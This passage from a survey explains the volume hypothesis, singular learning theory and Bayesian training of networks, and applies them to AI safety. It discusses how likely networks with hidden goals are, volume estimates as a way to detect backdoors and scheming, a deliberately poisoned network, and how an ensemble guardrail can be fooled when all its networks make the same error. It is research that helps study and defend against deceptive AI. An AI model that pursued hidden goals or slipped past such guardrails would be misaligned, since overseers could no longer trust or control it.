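Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a more elaborate constraint to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Before training, they assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, such as sports or gradient descent. They then built the network so that its score for each possible word is a sum,

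score = contributions of the concepts + remainder.

Anyone can read off which concepts raised a word's score and suppress one to see what changes. Some concepts come from the library and have labels, while others are unlabelled and capture what the library misses. On Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concepts together accounted for 0.89 of the model's predictions after the last stage of training.

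They present this as a way to shrink the near-optimal set. It rules out networks that fit the text equally well but can't express their scores in this form. It also gives every run the same list of labelled concepts and the same way of adding up contributions, which makes runs easier to compare and inspect. The loss in performance appears moderate. The model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%.

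Madsen and colleagues say that different runs will still have different weights. For example, two runs could both give the word "approve" a score of 2, one with 1.5 from "legal compliance" and 0.5 from "cost", and the other with those numbers swapped. They would give the same answers until a query came up in which only the cost had changed.

A label can also leave out part of what a concept contains. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would still be exactly right, but the label would be incomplete. Similarly, a variable labelled "public procurement" could also carry information about whether an answer helps one particular company, and someone reading the list of contributions would see only procurement.

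## Estimating how common each kind of solution is

Changing one part of a training run at a time shows what influenced the result, but not which kinds of solution to expect. One way to predict that is to ignore the path training takes and count the solutions of each kind. If nearly all the weight settings that fit the data give one kind of network, most methods of finding a fit should return that kind. According to the volume hypothesis, among networks that fit the training data, training tends to return the kinds that fill the most weight space, the space of all possible weight settings.

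Suppose a program draws each weight of a small network at random between −1 and 1. One way of fitting the data requires two of the weights to be within 0.1 of particular values, and the others can take any value. Another way requires five weights to be that precise. Each of these weights has a one-in-ten chance of landing in its required range, so the first solution fills 1% of weight space and the second fills 0.001%. A random draw is therefore a thousand times as likely to produce the first, even if both have the same loss.

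Drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior is the distribution of starting weights, and the networks that remain are draws from the posterior. This posterior is over a network's weights, unlike the Scientist AI's target, which is a posterior about the world. If gradient descent gave the same results as these draws, someone judging a predictor could ask how much of weight space networks with hidden goals fill, without studying individual training runs.

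### Comparing gradient descent with random draws

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random drawing, using networks that tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained a million networks on the same 10,000 pictures until each made no training errors, then identified each network's function by its labels for 100 test pictures, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. Random draws would almost never fit all 10,000 training pictures, so the researchers calculated the results of random drawing with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

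The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each method's results. The two methods' probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random draws. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimizers and for networks that classify clothing or film reviews. They conclude that most of the inductive bias comes from the network's design, and that the optimizer makes only second-order differences.

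Those smaller differences could still matter for hidden goals. In the digit experiment, 2.3% of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared among a million random draws, but only 0.04% of the draws gave functions that training never found. If both methods produced each function with the same probability, these two shares would be about equal. The experiment also described each function only by its labels for 100 ordinary test pictures, which is a coarse description.

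In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues named the volume hypothesis and tested it by drawing weights at random. Their guess-and-check method kept a network only if it classified every training picture correctly. This is feasible only with very little data, so they used 2 to 32 pictures from two classes. Their network had more than 10,000 weights, enough to fit the training pictures while getting all 10,000 test pictures wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test pictures as trained networks with similar loss.

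That comparison depends on matching the losses. Chiang and colleagues say gradient descent would otherwise do much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. They also used gradient-free search methods on larger training sets and again found similar test accuracy. They acknowledge that this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, because these searches don't draw fits in proportion to their volume.

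Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the guess-and-check comparison. Chiang and colleagues had also started gradient descent from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so once a network classifies every training picture correctly, its loss is already tiny and training almost stops. With 16 training pictures of zeros and sevens, networks trained from these weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy, against 82.8% for guessed ones. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The guessed networks didn't improve with standard weights, because scaling their weights doesn't change which class gets the higher score.

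Peleg and Hein then ran gradient descent on guessed networks that already made no training errors, and almost all of them improved. Networks that score 96% must therefore be only a small share of the networks that fit the training data, yet gradient descent finds them.

They also varied the network's size to separate the effects of its design from those of the optimizer. Widening the network improved the trained networks but hardly affected the guessed ones, so they credit the improvement to gradient descent. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse and either worsened the trained ones or left them unchanged, which they attribute to the design. They don't claim depth is harmful when there is more data.

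The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement between studies. For example, *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) examined networks with up to a million weights and larger training sets, and found that the most common low-loss networks generally did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore tested training sets of intermediate size. They restricted each weight to 1 or −1 and estimated how many settings fit all the training pictures at each level of test accuracy. Their method takes a random walk through weight space and makes the walk less likely to return to accuracy levels it has visited often. The correction needed to visit all levels equally often shows how common each one is.

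The table gives test accuracy for the basic design on handwritten digits. The "random draws" figure is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data. Full gradient descent uses every training picture at each step.

| Training pictures | Random draws | Stochastic gradient descent | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
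| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The gap also shrank as the number of pictures rose from 30 to 600 for two other network designs and for pictures of clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data increase.

However, the gap in accuracy shrinks partly because every method has less room to improve. With 30 pictures, random draws made 1.7 times as many test errors as full gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On the clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These results don't clearly show that the optimizer's influence would disappear with enough data.

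Gradient descent can also fail to reach the more common solutions. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the early fitting to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass. Gradient descent traps the network in a solution that generalizes badly, even though solutions that generalize well occupy more of weight space.

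### Why simple functions fill more of weight space

Even random draws generalize much better than chance, so a network's design must favour some functions before training begins. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) measured this preference on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. The paper measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list.

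Across 100 million random draws of the weights, the chance of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel. For example, a particular function with K = 30 is about a thousand times less likely than one with K = 20, but there are about a thousand times as many of them. Before training, the network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of either complexity.

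A slightly weaker preference for simplicity upsets this balance. Mingard and colleagues weakened it by using larger random weights in a type of network that is sensitive to their size. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they were more likely than the simple ones. After training on half of the 128 inputs, these networks made many more errors on the other half than networks with smaller random weights did when the correct function was simple.

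The same counting applies to hidden goals. Networks with one particular hidden goal may be extremely rare, but there are many possible hidden goals, and the risk depends on the combined volume of all the networks that have one.

Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in image networks, though they could not calculate all the probabilities for these networks and had to use a different measure of complexity. They also say that gradient descent may add useful biases, and that simplicity is probably one of many biases in neural networks.

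*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network generalizes if its weights are drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data. Nobody could draw weights this way in practice. If a small network fits the data, a large network can reproduce that small network in a vast number of ways, for instance by leaving different units unused. These copies fill much more of weight space than the fits that generalize badly.

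Suppose the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D. With n examples, a random fit is probably wrong on at most a fraction wdWD/n of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 10, this fraction is 30,000/n, or 1% for three million examples. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for data with some wrong labels. Both bounds, like a low training loss, still allow bad errors on rare inputs.

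The volume hypothesis fails for some designs. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, which fills in a table's missing entries by multiplying several smaller tables together. It proves that random fits generalize worse than gradient descent when these tables are wide enough, but generalize well when enough of them are multiplied.

### Flatness

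A solution is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that a solution twice as flat along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume. For a network with only 1,000 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

Gradient descent could also favour flat solutions for a reason unrelated to volume. If the curvature of the loss (the rate at which its slope changes) is too high, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is above 20. University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research that found that such instabilities push training towards flatter solutions. The flatness of trained networks is therefore not enough to confirm the volume hypothesis.

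The flatness of the loss at one point also depends on which weights the network uses to represent its function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a × b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss, but the curvature along b is 2 for the first pair and 200 for the second.

### The free energy of a solution

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, has a measure of complexity, λ, that avoids this problem. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) explain it in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Around a solution, there is a region of weights whose loss is at most c above the minimum. As c approaches zero, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ. With a larger λ, the volume shrinks faster and the data must determine the weights more precisely.

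In the two-weight example, a loss of at most c means that w1 + w2 is within √c of 2. The width of this strip is proportional to c^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the data fixed both weights, λ would be 1. In general, λ is half the number of weights if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and it can be much smaller if many changes to the weights don't affect the answers. The LessWrong post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* therefore argues that large networks are effectively smaller than they look, and that broad, flat regions only partly explain why these networks generalize.

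We can now compare two solutions by their share of the posterior over weights. With the logarithmic loss, n examples with an average loss of L multiply a solution's posterior weight by e^(−nL). Nearby weights count only if their average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, and their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

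free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where

- n is the number of training examples,
- L is the solution's average loss per example, in nats,
- λ is its effective complexity, and
- ln n is the natural logarithm of n.

The solution with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior.

Suppose two solutions differ by 100 in λ. The simpler one is favored unless its average loss is higher by more than 100 × ln n / n. This margin is about 0.0014 nats per example with a million examples and about 0.00002 with a hundred million. If the simpler solution's loss is higher by 0.001 nats, it is favored at a million examples, but the more complex one is favored beyond about 1.4 million.

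When two solutions have equal losses, which one is more probable depends only on λ. If a hidden goal added 100 to λ without lowering the loss, the odds in favour of the simpler solution would be n¹⁰⁰ to one, or 10⁶⁰⁰ to one for a million examples, so the goal would almost never appear in a draw from this posterior. But if the mechanism behind the goal also improved predictions slightly, enough data would favour the network that has it. With ten trillion examples, an improvement of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per example would be enough.

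The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than ln n. Suppose the simpler solution's volume is e^(−2000) × c^λ, while the other's lacks the factor e^(−2000). This factor adds 2,000 to the simpler solution's free energy, which is more than its advantage of about 1,382 at a million examples. Comparing values of λ is therefore not always enough, and Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself.

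### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its outputs differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The distance moved is the radius in that direction. For a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average, over all directions, of the radius raised to the power N. They adapted this method from *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which used the training loss instead of the KL divergence.

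Sampling random directions can severely underestimate volume in high dimensions, because a few very long directions contribute almost all the volume and random directions almost never come close to them. For example, suppose a region with 1,000 dimensions extends a distance of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the rest. A typical random direction gives a radius of about 1.41, which implies a volume proportional to 1.41¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The true volume is proportional to 10⁵⁰⁰, so the estimate is too small by about 350 orders of magnitude, and a few thousand more samples would hardly help.

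Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting the average for that choice. They identify these directions from records that the optimizer Adam already keeps during training. The resulting estimates are larger and almost certainly more accurate, because the method has at most a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude. The estimates are therefore reliable lower bounds, but nobody knows how far they fall below the true volumes.

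Pythia 31M is a language model with 31 million weights. If a network's weights were drawn at random from the distribution of starting weights, the estimated chance that it would give similar answers to Pythia 31M on 20 pieces of text is about one in 10^360,000,000.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image networks, each with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally. The other, which they call poisoned, had an extra loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of pictures. Both fitted the ordinary training pictures well, but the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller estimated volume. Its estimated volume was still smaller when they measured it using only training pictures on which the two networks behaved alike.

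The result suggests that volume estimates might reveal unwanted behaviour without an input that triggers it, and Scherlis and Belrose hope to use them to find backdoors and scheming. But poisoning changed the network's behaviour on many pictures, while a hidden goal might change behaviour on very few queries. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000.

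Volume normally falls during training as a network learns more, so a small volume could reflect useful knowledge as well as a hidden goal. Comparing two lower bounds is also risky, because the method might underestimate one volume much more than the other. Scherlis and Belrose address this partly by reporting results with and without the adjusted directions. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume both times, although one extreme sample dominated the unadjusted estimate for the ordinary network.

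### From volume to the outcome of training

A volume estimate gives the chance of finding a network by random drawing. To get the chance that training returns it, one also needs to know how strongly training favours that region. Scherlis and Belrose express this as a product. For two kinds of network, A and B, with similarly low loss,

odds that training returns A rather than B = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B).

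The density of a region is its probability after training divided by its probability at the start. Suppose networks with a hidden goal fill a billionth as much space as equally accurate networks without one. If training favours both equally, about one run in a billion returns a network with the goal. If training raises the density a million times more for networks with the goal, about one run in a thousand does. Bengio and colleagues' proposed bound on dangerous predictors requires a limit on that increase.

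*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that training would match the posterior over weights under idealized conditions, in which the random noise in gradient descent is constant, equally strong in every direction, and of the right overall strength. Scherlis and Belrose note that real noise is stronger in steeper directions, and they think the strict version of the volume hypothesis is probably false. They find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends in each basin, but not where it ends within one. When training is path-dependent, even this weaker version may not hold for runs that start from a particular set of pre-trained weights.

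An estimate for one network also covers only the region around it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that many small regions can together fill more space than a few large ones. To find how common a hidden goal is, one would have to add up the volumes of all regions whose networks have such a goal, including regions no training run has reached.

None of these experiments estimated volumes for a network as large as a current language model. The largest network Scherlis and Belrose measured was Pythia 31M. Steerling-8B, which is small by current standards, has about 260 times as many weights. Researchers have made random changes to the weights of a trained 7-billion-weight language model and counted how many of the changes improved its performance on a task. These counts measure how common useful variants are near one trained network, but not how much of the whole weight space each kind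 of solution fills.

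## Checking networks trained to give Bayesian answers

Researchers can't yet count the solutions available to a large network, but they can train a network on a problem small enough to have a known Bayesian answer and measure how far the network's answers are from it.

### How a network learns to output a posterior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a training method that needs only a program for drawing examples from the prior. At each step, the program draws a task from the prior, generates a small dataset from that task and hides one of the labels. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes the rest of the dataset as input and returns probabilities for the hidden label, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to lower the logarithmic loss. After training, the network can predict labels in a new dataset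 without any change to its weights.

Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. The program draws a coin, tosses it three times and gives the network the first two results to predict the third. When the first two tosses are heads, the third is heads 80.6% of the time, so 0.806 is the answer with the lowest average loss. Bayes' rule gives the same number. Two heads raise the probability that the coin is biased from 0.5 to 0.764, and 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 ≈ 0.806. The training data contain only tosses, but the best way to predict them is to compute the posterior.

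Müller and colleagues prove this in general. The training loss equals the average KL divergence between the exact answers and the network's, plus a term that doesn't depend on the network. So if some setting of the weights gives the exact answers, any network that reaches the lowest loss gives the exact answer wherever it is defined. This is the uniqueness claim for the Scientist AI in a smaller setting.

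Their first test used random smooth functions, for which a formula gives the exact posterior. The network's predictions and error bars were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more datasets. In a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answers than two standard approximations did. It was also more than 200 times as fast as one and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other. Researchers call this approach amortized inference, because the heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later answer takes little computation.

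*Universal priors* (2026) reports a more demanding test, using problems in which the exact Bayesian estimator itself makes sizeable errors, so a network couldn't match the estimator just by being accurate. The network's answers were still very close to the estimator's. However, the unknown quantities in these problems came from one of only two, five or ten possible distributions. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found good approximations, but they became harder to achieve as the number of input dimensions and prior components grew, and a model of the whole world would have far more of both.

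### When the network behaves as if it had another prior

Müller and colleagues' program drew new tasks throughout training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead used a fixed list of tasks, drawn in advance from a normal distribution. Each task was a set of eight weights that turned eight inputs into one output, with some noise added. The network received up to 16 examples from one task and predicted each output from the examples before it. Training reused the tasks on the list, with new inputs and noise each time.

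Two Bayesian predictors are possible here. The list predictor, whose prior is the list of tasks, averages those tasks and gives more weight to the ones that fit the examples so far. No other predictor has a lower training loss. The second is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks the estimated weights towards zero. It gives the exact Bayesian answer when the prior is the whole normal distribution.

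A version with one weight shows how much the list predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the list contains only the weights 1 and −1, the noise has variance 0.25, and the only example is x = 1 with y = 0.5. The list predictor gives the weight 1 a probability of 0.98 and predicts 0.96 for the next x = 1. Ridge regression predicts 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4. If the true weight is 0.4, ridge regression's estimate will converge to 0.4 with further examples, while the probability the list predictor gives to the weight 1 will approach 1.

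With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the trained network closely matched the list predictor. With longer lists, it moved away from that optimum towards ridge regression and did much better than the list predictor on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues then kept the list fixed and trained on more examples of each task. For lists of about 1,000 to 16,000 tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to the list predictor. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and the extra training brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though solutions with a lower training loss existed.

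Too little training could explain this, so Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for two million steps, four times as long as before. Its threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and the longer training didn't change it. The network might also have stored the list imprecisely, so they blurred the list predictor's prior around each task, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor.

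They suspect that some inductive bias in training favours the broader prior. Weight decay lowered the threshold, which fits that explanation, although it also made the networks perform worse. Making the smaller network deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect.

The departure from the optimum improves predictions on new tasks, but it is less welcome to someone who chose a prior for safety reasons and expects the network to use it. The objective in this experiment had a unique optimum, which the researchers knew exactly, and above the threshold more training took the network further from it. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the Scientist AI closer to its posterior, but they would use it for larger networks as well as longer training. The results for the smaller network suggest that extra size might help.

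*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the same conflict more generally. Whenever training uses a finite sample from a larger source, there is one Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the sample and another whose prior is the source. Only the first, which memorizes the sample, minimizes the training loss, so a network that generalizes beyond the sample must not have reached that minimum.

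The conflict disappears if training keeps drawing new tasks from the intended prior, because the number of sampled tasks then has no fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues' plan has this advantage in principle, since the system would generate its own training examples. The conflict could return if the world model produced only a limited variety of theories. The inference machine might then treat those theories as a complete list or generalize beyond them in a way nobody chose.

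### When one solution gives way to another

How closely a network matches a Bayesian predictor can also change during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the regression experiment with a two-layer network and compared its answers with those of both predictors throughout training.

| Tasks on the list | What happened during training |
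|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | The network went straight to the list predictor |
| 16 to 128 | It first approached ridge regression, then changed to the list predictor |
| 182 or 256 | It ended between the two |
| 362 or more | It approached ridge regression and stayed there |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the network's error on new tasks therefore fell and later rose again. A developer who tested the network at the low point would have found that it handled new tasks well, but further training on the same kind of data would have made it handle them badly. In Raventós and colleagues' smaller networks, the step at which the answers were closest to ridge regression grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, for most numbers of tasks below the threshold. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the training time before the answers began to move away from ridge regression, so a short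 run could easily end before this change.

Carroll and colleagues explain the change by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free-energy formula, with training time replacing the number of examples. Ridge regression is simpler but fits the listed tasks less well, so the trade-off should favor it early in training and the list predictor later. A longer list makes the list predictor more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, which should delay the change.

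Their measurements partly support this account. Among networks that ended at the list predictor, the estimated complexity λ rose with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge regression at about the length where the detour began. But λ stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which may mean that these networks only partly matched the list predictor. The formula also implies that networks should always leave ridge regression eventually, yet those with 362 or more tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues mention limited network size, too little training and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but leave the question open.

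*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found comparable stages in networks that predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The sequences came from a fixed set of random rules. When the set was small, the network briefly behaved as if it had memorized only how common each symbol was under each rule. It then switched to the optimal memorizing predictor, which also uses the order of the symbols. When the set was large enough, the network skipped memorization and switched abruptly to a predictor that works for new rules.

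Predicting which solution a network will reach is harder when the solutions have nearly equal losses. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) tries to predict this from each predictor's loss and complexity, measuring complexity by the compressed length of a program that computes the predictor. In one set of classification problems with few tasks, the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and similar compressed lengths. The trained networks still ended very close to the memorizing predictor, so something in training other than loss and compressed length favoured it.

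### Uncertainty about the network itself

Even a network that comes close to the right posterior has a second source of uncertainty, which is uncertainty about its weights. In the coin example, the correct answer, averaged over the two kinds of coin, is 0.806. Training returns only a point estimate of the weights, and one run might answer 0.79 where another answers 0.83. Each answer reflects uncertainty about the coin but doesn't show how far the network is from 0.806.

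Most earlier work on Bayesian neural networks tried to represent this second kind of uncertainty with a distribution over weights. Bengio and colleagues instead propose that the Scientist AI's world model be a single network that generates many theories, so the distribution is over explanations of the world rather than networks. The inference machine is also a single network, trained partly on examples from the world model.

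They chose amortized inference because exact answers would take too long to compute. Finding the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires adding up the probabilities of every other way the grass could have become wet, including snow and sprinklers. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Methods that draw new samples for each question can be slow and can miss whole groups of explanations.

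Bengio and colleagues call the error that remains in such a network "computational uncertainty", because more computation can reduce it without more data from the world. They suggest putting a confidence interval around each predicted probability and making the guardrail stricter when the interval is wide. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.05 and the network returns 0.03 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08, a guardrail that uses the upper end would block the action. The network could also spend more time on a difficult question and generate explanations that narrow the interval.

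One kind of computational error has a predictable direction. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out, because it will underestimate how well those theories fit the data. For example, when predicting how large molecules behave, it might rate approximate chemical rules above the quantum physics behind them. They consider this bias useful, since a theory that nobody can compute with yields no predictions. But the bias also moves the approximate posterior away from the exact one, and more training runs with the same computing limits would probably repeat the error.

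### Evidence of overconfidence

Scientists already use networks of this kind to fit simulators to observations. A simulator might model an epidemic, with the infection rate as an unknown setting. Researchers run it many times with settings drawn from a prior, and train a network to infer the settings from the simulated results. The network can then estimate the infection rate in a real outbreak.

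*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the resulting posteriors were overconfident. A posterior's 90% credible region is the smallest set of values that holds 90% of its probability. If the network is well calibrated, this region should contain the true setting in 90% of new simulations. If it does so in only 75%, the regions are too small and the network is overconfident. This test doesn't require the exact posterior, because the researchers know which setting produced each simulation.

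They tested several algorithms, some of which don't use neural networks, on seven problems, including an epidemic, predators and prey, and the collision of two black holes. The training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, but using many didn't guarantee good calibration.

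All these algorithms would recover the true posterior under ideal conditions, as Hermans and colleagues point out, but users generally can't tell whether those conditions hold. The Scientist AI's guarantee in the limit of unlimited computing power has the same weakness. The direction of the error also matters, because a scientist who excludes plausible values may abandon a correct theory, while one who keeps too many only learns less. Similarly, a guardrail that is too sure an action is harmless can do more damage than one that is too doubtful.

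Testing the calibration of one amortized method on all the common problems took about 200 days of processor time. Methods that compute a posterior for one observation at a time took about 2,800 days, because the researchers had to repeat the whole procedure for each of 300 observations. So amortized inference has an advantage in safety as well as speed, since developers can test the same network that they will later use.

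A network can do well on this test and still make serious errors. For example, a network that ignored the observation and always returned the prior would be perfectly calibrated. The test also averages over simulations, at least 5,000 for each amortized network, so it can miss rare errors just as the training loss can. Finally, the study assumed that the simulator was an accurate model of reality, so its results concern only errors in the inference.

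### Averaging over several networks

An ensemble is the simplest way to represent uncertainty about the network. Hermans and colleagues built ensembles by training five networks on the same simulations and averaging their posteriors. The ensembles' credible regions contained the true setting more often than the average single network's did, but some ensembles were still overconfident. Giving each network its own random resample of the simulations didn't always help, perhaps because each network then had fewer distinct simulations to learn from.

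Training and running more networks takes more compute. Kim and colleagues reduced the compute needed to run an ensemble of eight language models by distilling it into one model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. But if the distilled model learns only the average answer, its output doesn't show whether the eight models agreed, which is useful information for a guardrail.

Developers can also change the training objective so that a single network gives more cautious answers. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) describes one such method, balancing, which usually produced networks that were well calibrated or underconfident. Balancing widens the posteriors without measuring how much different networks would disagree.

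Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead start with a prior distribution over the weights, update it on the simulations, draw many networks from the updated distribution and average their answers. With the usual normal prior on every weight, the average answer was badly calibrated even before training. They therefore adjusted the prior over weights until the average answer of the untrained networks was close to the simulator's own prior, which is well calibrated by definition.

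This kept the answers cautious even with about ten simulations, whereas ordinary networks were overconfident and excluded most of the plausible values. Delaunoy and colleagues also estimated two properties of the universe from simulations of how matter spreads through it. Generating 44,100 of these simulations took more than 35 million hours of processor time, about 800 hours each, so a method that needs only a few hundred simulations is valuable.

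The Bayesian networks were cautious, but they needed more simulations to become as informative as ordinary ones. Reducing the influence of the prior helped, and was necessary in the cosmology problem, but on other problems it sometimes made the networks overconfident again. Each answer also requires running every sampled network, so using a hundred networks takes a hundred times as much computation. The distribution over weights was an approximation that treated each weight as independent of the others.

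An earlier experiment approximated the posterior much better but took far more computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which would sample the exact posterior over weights if it ran forever. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, with a small image network and about 41,000 pictures from CIFAR10. The run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, whereas Jordan's image networks needed 64 passes to train fully.

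On ordinary test pictures, the average over 720 sampled networks was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks trained in the usual way. On corrupted pictures, it was the worst of the five methods compared, and with heavy corruption even a single ordinary network did better. A more faithful posterior over weights can therefore give worse answers on unfamiliar inputs, where a guardrail most needs a reliable measure of its uncertainty.

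Izmailov and colleagues also observed that averaging can correct overconfidence in individual networks. For some pictures, the sampled networks alternated between giving the right label a probability near 1 and giving it one near 0. The averaged prediction was therefore uncertain, even though each network was almost certain.

### Five networks and one decision

Suppose a developer trains five inference networks that differ only in their seeds, and uses them in a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if their mean estimate of the probability of harm is above 0.05. For one proposed action, the networks return 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.40. The mean is 0.098, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the developer had trained only one network, equally likely to be any of these five, there would have been an 80% chance of approving the action, because four of the five estimates are below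 0.05.

Ordinary predictors might disagree like this only because the data don't settle the question. These networks should already account for that uncertainty in their answers. The posterior gives one correct probability for the query, so at most one of the values 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40 can be exactly right. The disagreement shows that some of the networks are not optimal, but not which ones.

The decision also depends on how the guardrail combines the answers. The median is 0.02, which would allow the action. Kim and colleagues' ensembles average the logarithms of the probabilities, which here gives about 0.043, also below the limit. Of these methods, the guardrail blocks the action only with the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is the right choice if each network is equally likely to be correct, because the overall probability of harm is then the average of the five networks' probabilities.

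Five runs may be too few to include a network that flags the action, but training more networks doesn't always make it safer to rely on the mean. With 19 answers of 0.02 and one of 0.40, the mean is 0.039 and the action passes.

Blocking the action whenever any network exceeds the limit would avoid this dilution, but it would also block more harmless actions. If each of 20 networks independently exceeded the limit on 1% of harmless actions, the guardrail would block about 18% of them.

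All these rules depend on the networks making different mistakes. Suppose the exact posterior probability of harm is 0.30, but all five networks return 0.02 because they trained on examples from the same world model, which never generated the theory that predicts harm. The mean is 0.02 and the networks agree, so the action passes every rule above. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT also agreed on some wrong answers. The same could happen if every network assigned too little probability to a theory that takes a lot of computation to evaluate.

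A bias in training can have this effect even when the examples are good. If Raventós and colleagues trained an ensemble above their threshold, its members would probably agree closely on the answers of ridge regression, and someone who saw only this agreement might wrongly conclude that they had reached the training optimum. Raventós and colleagues could detect the difference because they had a formula for the exact answer. A developer without such a formula could train networks of different designs on examples from separately built world models. This would expose errors that differ between the networks, but would miss any error that all the designs and world models share.

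## Looking for different goals behind equal training scores

A network that answers badly on unfamiliar queries may just be making mistakes. To find out that it has learned a different goal, researchers need a situation where the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour, and the network competently does what the rival goal requires. Such situations are easiest to build in video games, where the first demonstrations were done.

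### Game-playing agents

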